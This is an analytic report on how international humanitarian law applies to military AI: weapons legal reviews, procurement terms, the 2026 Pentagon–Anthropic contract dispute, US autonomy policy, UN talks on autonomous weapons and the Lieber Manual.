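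Anna Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy, thinks the problem begins long before an officer sees a recommendation. In *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), she argues that people and decision-support systems shape each other. Developers build their assumptions into the software, and its output then influences what officers notice and how they classify it. For example, a system that looks for threats by analysing how people walk may flag a disabled civilian because its training data included no similar gaits. An officer who also finds the movement suspicious will probably not correct the mistake.

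Greipl therefore doubts that giving people control at one fixed point, such as the final approval, is enough. She wants safeguards throughout a system's life, from the decision to fund it to the assessment after its use. She treats automation bias as well documented, although the Israeli experiment casts some doubt on it for targeting. Her example does not depend on that bias, because the officer could distrust machines in general and still accept this recommendation for matching an existing prejudice.

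### How a legal review works

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Meier cites an estimate that only about 20 states conduct such reviews. The United States is not a party to the protocol but has reviewed weapons under its own policy since 1974.

Take the drone described earlier, which hunts for command posts by their radio signals. The reviewers would proceed roughly as follows:

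1. They decide whether the drone is a new weapon, means or method of warfare. It clearly is.
2. They collect its technical description and test results, preferably while engineers can still change the design.
3. They check for a treaty or customary rule that specifically bans or restricts it. Under the US procedure they also ask whether its intended use is calculated to cause superfluous injury, and whether it is inherently indiscriminate.
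4. Because the drone selects targets itself, they examine whether it can operate within the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano recommend this step in *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) for systems that make such assessments on their own.
5. They reject the drone, approve it or approve it with conditions. They might bar its use in towns, where hospitals and aid agencies also use radios.

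The US military then requires a final review before it fields the weapon. If reviewers find that normal use would be unlawful, the project should end. Officials can still reject an approved drone for other reasons.

Netta Goussac, a weapons-law specialist, and Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland, describe how AI makes this process harder in *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025). AI has so many military uses that states must decide which ones to review and against which rules. Reviewers need to foresee a system's effects, but its performance can be unreliable and hard to test. Companies often hold the data needed to judge a system, and contracts or trade secrets may prevent them from sharing that data. Developers also keep changing the system.

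The last problem is the hardest for a one-time review to handle, because a targeting program, unlike a rifle, may be updated several times in the months after it passes. Goussac and Liivoja return to this problem in *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (2026), asking when a modified system becomes new enough to need another review.

Vestner and Borgesano suggest borrowing a test from the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert guide to the law on cyber operations. It requires a new review after "significant changes", but not after minor ones that leave the operational effects unchanged. The two are hard to tell apart. Suppose retraining raises a program's overall accuracy from 94 to 96 percent but makes it worse at recognising ambulances. An engineer might record this as a small improvement even though it should prompt another legal review.

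Jenks gives the harder case of a weapon that circles over the battlefield and uses radar images to add new targets to its library. If an enemy deceives it, the weapon may learn to identify targets wrongly after the legal review is finished. No lawyer can review each change in flight, so the original review would have to limit what the weapon may learn or forbid it to learn during a mission.

In their 2026 post, Goussac and Liivoja also look for a legal basis wider than Article 36. They rely on Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to respect the conventions and ensure respect for them. They read this duty as supporting reviews of systems that are not weapons and of systems already in use. If governments accepted this reading, it would close the gap that Meier identified.

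A tool could pass every review and still make a war more destructive, because a review determines whether an army can use the tool lawfully, not how often it should attack. Shereshevsky contrasts human analysts who find 100 lawful targets in a year with a system that finds 50 a day, more than 180 times as many. Armies don't have to attack every lawful target, and in the past they often lacked the capacity to do so.

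### Putting the law into the contract

Maria Tolppa, a researcher at NATO's cyber defence centre, proposes managing compliance throughout a system's life. In *New Technologies, Armed Conflict, and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), she says armies should secure access to a system's test evidence, known limitations and update history, and to the documents they need to correct, suspend or withdraw it. Reviewers should examine the system as people will use it, including its likely failures and its data. The Minab strike is a good reason to include the data. She also says clearly defined events, such as retraining the system or using it in a new setting, should trigger a new assessment.

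In *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026), Anke Allenhöfer, a lawyer at a defence technology company and a German reserve officer, explains how governments could obtain all this. They would break the law of armed conflict down into criteria they can verify, and exclude any product that fails them. Bidders would earn extra points for qualities such as explainability and ease of auditing. The contract would require the manufacturer to cooperate with repeated reviews and make any changes needed.

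Allenhöfer's proposal has a practical advantage over a new treaty because governments already buy these systems and can change the terms of purchase now. It also addresses the companies' control of information, since an army that has paid for the test data is entitled to them. She hopes that if several large buyers set similar criteria, manufacturers will apply them to everything they sell. Rewards for careful design would benefit her employer's industry, which is not in itself a reason to reject them.

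Some of the criteria will be much easier to write than others. A buyer can test how often a program mistakes an ambulance for a troop carrier, but no test can certify that a commander will judge proportionality well. Laura Bruun and Goussac warn in *Collaboration without over-reliance* (2026) that states may rely too heavily on industry to make military AI "lawful by design".

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

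A dispute in early 2026 tested how far contracts can limit the military's use of AI. The Pentagon wanted AI suppliers to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic, whose Claude models the Pentagon was already using, insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The company argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans for either use, and that a private supplier should not decide how the military operates within the law.

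The talks collapsed at the end of February. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger national security. Anthropic sued. In late March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation. At that point the litigation was continuing and the company was still shut out of Pentagon contracts.

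OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the February break. The wording it published allowed all lawful uses and barred its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon writes its own policy, so it could loosen part of that restriction without renegotiating the contract.

Allenhöfer assumes that the government wants strict terms and the company must meet them. In this case, the company wanted the stricter terms, and the government could punish it and turn to a competitor. The Pentagon had a reasonable point that elected governments, not software companies, should set the limits on military force. But "any lawful use" adds no safeguard where the law is unclear, and civilians harmed by a system can't enforce a contract between its maker and an army. Allenhöfer calls procurement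 an interim measure until states agree on binding rules.

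## Whether existing law is enough for autonomous weapons and other military AI

States in the Group of Governmental Experts in Geneva still disagree about whether autonomous weapons need the binding rules that Allenhöfer is waiting for. The blog's 2026 series on these weapons examined several national positions, including China's and Russia's. Gerald Mako, an affiliate of a Central Asia research centre at Cambridge University, and Aasim Al-Thani, a fellow at the Gulf International Forum, wrote the post on the United States.

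### The American position

US policy rests on the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators can apply appropriate levels of human judgment when they use weapons with autonomous functions. The directive also requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. They must review a weapon again if changes to its algorithms, missions or targets take it outside what they approved. The deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need.

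The directive bans no particular weapon, as the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told the news site Breaking Defense in 2023. It also doesn't require a person to approve each strike. In 2021 a colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements said that someone had to authorise every engagement, but *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls him "simply wrong". Mako and Al-Thani interpret the standard as requiring people to be able to understand, intervene in and override a system "when necessary". Nobody can override a drone that has lost its radio link, so for some weapons all the human judgment has to come before launch.

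US delegates in Geneva make three arguments for this flexible approach. One is that the law of armed conflict already requires human judgment in applying distinction, proportionality and precautions, so it needs no new definitions. This is correct, but those rules don't specify how long before a strike the judgment may come, or how much a commander must know about a building the drone has yet to find. One army could limit its drone to an hour over a few streets and another could allow a week over a province, and both could claim to be exercising judgment.

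The delegates also argue that fixed standards would handicap US forces against enemies who face no such limits. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande share this concern about rivals. They write that Russia, without Western ethical or regulatory limits, has come closest to a fully autonomous drone with its V2U. But they are inconsistent, stating first that nobody has fielded complete autonomy on a drone and later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The concern about rivals is a better argument for insisting that they accept the same rules than for having no rules. The United States already accepts the rule of proportionality, even though some of its enemies ignore it.

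Finally, US delegates say that people remain accountable. Commanders set the limits of a mission, operators monitor it and lawyers review the weapon beforehand. But Jenks's example of the two aircraft showed that a reasonable mistake may leave no one criminally liable, even when a person is responsible.

At the Group's session of 2–6 March 2026, over 70 states supported a binding standard of "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human judgment and control" that would apply from a weapon's design through its use. The US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

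The two phrases would have different effects because good faith and care describe how a commander behaves, while control concerns what a person can still make the weapon do. A conscientious commander could show good faith and care before launching a weapon that nobody can recall. The American reply is that focusing too much on technical control can obscure commanders' and operators' duty to answer for the attack.

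### A loitering munition in the Red Sea

Mako and Al-Thani illustrate the dispute with a US destroyer in the Red Sea that launches a loitering munition towards a vessel the crew suspects is hostile. A loitering munition is a drone that can circle while it looks for a target and then crashes into it. Software identifies and tracks the vessel and any escorts or small boats nearby, but the operator must exercise judgment before authorising the engagement. They say this meets the US standard and keeps pace with the threat. They warn that a rigid requirement of meaningful human control could keep operators in "constant manual mode" and slow them down.

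The example doesn't separate the two standards very well. A person decides on the attack with current information and can refuse, which would probably count as meaningful control too. Many of the states that want a binding rule ask for "context-appropriate" control, which allows lighter supervision in open water than in a city.

Suppose instead that jamming cuts the radio link after the operator approves the attack on the vessel, and the munition can switch to one of the small boats on its own. Under the US standard, the commander might have judged before launch that every boat within five kilometres was an escort, and let the munition choose among them. That could be reasonable far from any port or fishing ground.

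Under the stricter standard, the navy would probably have to show that someone could still stop the munition if a fishing boat came within range. If nobody could, engineers might have to restrict it to attacking the approved vessel or make it ditch in the sea when the link fails. An enemy with a good jammer could easily defeat a munition designed to ditch. The American worry that the standard would hamper operations is therefore real, but it concerns weapons that can act without a link, not operators forced to steer by hand.

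### The case for new rules

Supporters of a treaty argue that autonomous weapons are coming into use faster than the law is developing. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a paper from a coalition of campaign groups, points to autonomous weapons on the battlefield in Ukraine. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) cites "legal, ethical, accountability, and security concerns" about such weapons. In PBS's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly call for international rules and warn of a widening gap between what the technology can do and what the rules restrain.

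Since 2021, the ICRC has asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently predict, and those designed or used to attack people. It would allow the rest only with limits on their targets and on the area, duration and scale of their use, and if a person can intervene and switch them off. During a UN arms conference in November, the ICRC urged states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act now to preserve meaningful human control.

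This proposal largely answers the American objection to a single threshold, because the limits could vary with the weapon and the setting. A treaty could also settle in advance some questions that current law leaves to each commander, such as how long a drone may search for targets.

The ban on attacking people is harder to justify by civilian protection alone, since a weapon that attacks soldiers in an isolated trench may endanger no civilians. The ban also rests on an ethical belief that a machine should not decide to kill a human being. None of the three American arguments addresses that belief, and the claim that a commander remains accountable won't persuade someone who objects to a machine making that decision.

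Human Rights Watch accepts that the Pentagon takes its process seriously, but in a review of the 2023 directive it calls the policy an "inadequate response" to the risks. A treaty would bind other armies too, and a new defense secretary couldn't rewrite it alone.

Mako and Al-Thani's conclusion is closer to the critics' position than their account of US policy might suggest. Citing the reports on Lavender, they warn that in a long war the flexible standard could become "more formal than substantive". They want minimum review protocols, more explainable systems and tiered control requirements for high-risk functions.

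The United States would give up part of its position by adopting tiered requirements, since each tier would be a fixed standard for some class of weapon. But US delegates already accept much of the reasoning behind tiers. They think a defensive system that shoots down drones may need less real-time human input than a loitering munition over a city. Writing that distinction into Directive 3000.09 would be a modest step and would give outsiders something definite to check, which the word "appropriate" does not.

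### Changing the law without a treaty

Writers in the blog's series on the 2026 CyCon conference offer a third view. Tolppa thinks existing law can govern military AI if armies put it into practice. Because large-scale treaty reform remains difficult, she expects the law to develop through weapons reviews, technical standards, military manuals, national legal positions and the daily work of legal advisers. Liivoja (2026), in *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age*, also calls broad treaty reform "unrealistic for the time being".

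Official positions matter here because states make customary law as well as treaties. Liivoja says the legal weight of these statements is unsettled, but that they at least help lawyers interpret treaties and provide evidence of what states believe custom requires. Governments can issue such statements immediately, but the process favours those with enough lawyers to publish detailed positions. If a government stays silent, others may define the rule without it.

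Liivoja is more hopeful about narrow, technical changes. The ICRC is leading work on a digital emblem, an electronic counterpart to the red cross that would mark the computers of protected medical units. Attackers would need to be able to check for it without revealing themselves, and the units would need a way to switch it off when it put them at risk. States could adopt it by revising an annex to Additional Protocol I through a simplified procedure. They managed something similar when they added the red crystal emblem. But the digital emblem would create no new protection, and many hospitals and aid groups would not qualify to display it.

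### When a cyber operation counts as an attack

Cyber operations show that much can remain uncertain even when everyone agrees that the old rules apply. Additional Protocol I defines an attack as an act of violence against an adversary, whether offensive or defensive. The full rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply only if an operation meets that definition. Liivoja sets out five possible answers to the question of which cyber operations meet it, from narrowest to broadest. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

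| What counts as an attack | Who supports this answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No cyber operation, because none is violent in itself | Nobody in public | None |
| An operation expected to injure people or physically damage objects | All the experts behind the Tallinn Manual 2.0 | Malware makes a turbine break apart |
| One that stops a system working until someone replaces physical parts | Most of those experts, who treated this as damage; Ukraine | Malware ruins a power station's control boards |
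| One that disables a system without physical damage | A minority of those experts | Malware locks a railway's booking computers |
| One that corrupts or destroys data, even if the system still works | Several states, more recently | Intruders erase a city's land records |

Suppose an army plans to lock the computers that pay pensions in an enemy city for a month. It expects no injuries or broken equipment, and technicians could restore the system by reinstalling the software. Under the two readings of the treaty that require physical harm or new parts, this isn't an attack, so the army would not have to apply the proportionality test. If disabling a system is enough, the same treaty makes the operation an unlawful attack on a civilian object.

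Liivoja explains that this problem arose because the treaty's drafters, working in the 1970s, could hardly have predicted how valuable digital data would become, not because they wrote vaguely. Rules written without reference to any technology can usually cover a new weapon, but they may fail when technology changes what is worth attacking.

This weakens the claim that existing law is enough, though the comparison with autonomous weapons is imperfect. A drone that fires a missile is clearly carrying out an attack. The uncertainty about autonomous weapons is over how much human judgment the law requires and when, and more official statements might reduce it. But nearly a decade after the Tallinn Manual 2.0 appeared in 2017, governments still disagree about which cyber operations count as attacks, so clarifying the law gradually can take a very long time.

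AI makes the question more urgent because, as Liivoja notes, it is already making cyber operations faster and more autonomous. Directive 3000.09 does not help answer it. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that the directive excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, which other Pentagon policies govern.

### The Lieber Manual

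West Point's contribution to this gradual process is the *Lieber Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*. Michael Schmitt and Sean Watts lead the project, and Klaudia Klonowska manages it. Drafting began on 15 January 2025, and the institute expects the work to continue into 2027. The manual is intended for commanders, legal advisers and others who need a practical guide to how international law applies to AI.

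The project overlaps heavily with the blog. Watts is one of the blog's two editors-in-chief, and Schmitt wrote its best-known defence of Gospel and Lavender. The Singapore workshop that led to a series of posts also contributed to the manual. Other workshops have covered AI in naval warfare, cyber operations and the law on chemical, biological and nuclear materials. In May 2025 the Strauss Center held a workshop with AI companies.

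An expert manual has no legal force. Governments make international law, and courts use the writings of leading scholars only as an aid to determining what that law is. A manual can still become very influential if it is clear and appears before governments have made up their minds. Even lawyers who disagree with such a manual organise their arguments around it. The Tallinn Manuals, which Schmitt also directed, are an example. When Ukraine recently set out its view of cyber attacks, it described that view as a middle position between the majority of the Tallinn experts and a broader reading. Vestner and Borgesano borrowed another Tallinn test for their proposal on reviewing updated software.

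That influence makes the choice of experts important. The project's news page lists nine partner institutions, four of which belong to armed forces. Five of the nine are American, including the Naval War College and the Army Cyber Institute, and the others are in Britain, the Netherlands and Singapore. The institute promises to work with experts from around the world and consult governments, which could broaden the range of views. But if most of the drafters come from what Luban calls the military culture, the manual may present that culture's reading of the law as settled.

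How experts reach agreement can have a similar effect. The Tallinn experts' rule on cyber attacks used the definition they all accepted, which was the narrowest one with any public support. The manual reported broader views as majority and minority opinions, but a busy legal adviser might read only the rule. A manual on AI that set out disagreements prominently would be less convenient but more accurate.

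### The November decision and the revised directive

The Group of Governmental Experts finished its three-year mandate on 5 September 2026 with a text that all 128 participating states accepted, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*. Human Rights Watch called the final report "significantly watered down" but noted record support for negotiating binding rules. A review conference of the weapons convention was to decide in November what to do next.

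The negotiators began with more ambitious proposals. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair the relevant committee, suggested 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). Seven countries from different regions had wanted 25 days and a draft in 2027. Halfway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots gave its count of supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The United States and Russia, which have the technology, were reluctant to accept binding rules, according to The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

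The conference decides by consensus, so a single government could have blocked any result. After talks that ran into the early hours of 21 November, states agreed to launch "the elaboration of an international instrument" over two years. The New Indian Express reports that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". The conference's president, Julien Thöni, expects states to use the coming talks to work out which weapons the law of armed conflict forbids and which ones they should regulate. Campaigners called the outcome disappointing.

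Their disappointment is understandable because a protocol to the convention would be a treaty, whereas an "instrument" could be a political declaration. The United States and Russia have therefore conceded nothing on binding rules. Still, states have agreed to start writing rules after years of discussing whether to do so. The decision makes the third view look slightly too pessimistic, although Tolppa and Liivoja were discussing broad treaty reform, and one nonbinding text would not prove them wrong.

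Meanwhile, US policy is under revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. As of early December, there is no public sign that the Pentagon has issued the update, so the 2023 version appears to remain in force.

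The memorandum could lead to a looser directive or a stricter one. It tells agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers" to rapid deployment, but also to ensure that AI systems are reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action when needed. This definition is close to what many people mean by human control, a term the US delegation had rejected in Geneva three months earlier. But it falls short of meaningful human control because it doesn't specify who must be able to act, or whether they must be able to act before a strike.

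Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum to warn that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He pointed out that the current policy limits where autonomous weapons may operate and requires that operators be able to stop an engagement. He also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon body developing such weapons, has any staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm.

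Bondar and Mande want the new directive to cover software that selects targets and directs other weapons, as well as the drones that carry out the strikes. They mainly want to help the United States field autonomous systems faster, but the change would also bring more software under senior review. Their definition still covers only systems that can attack without further human intervention. It would exclude a program that recommends a school as a target for an officer to approve, so the change would not close the gap Meier identified.

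Meanwhile, the Pentagon is going ahead without the new rules. The Autonomous Warfare Group was set up in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million, and the request for fiscal year 2027 was roughly $54 billion. Hegseth has since proposed a separate Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo has now set deadlines for establishing it.
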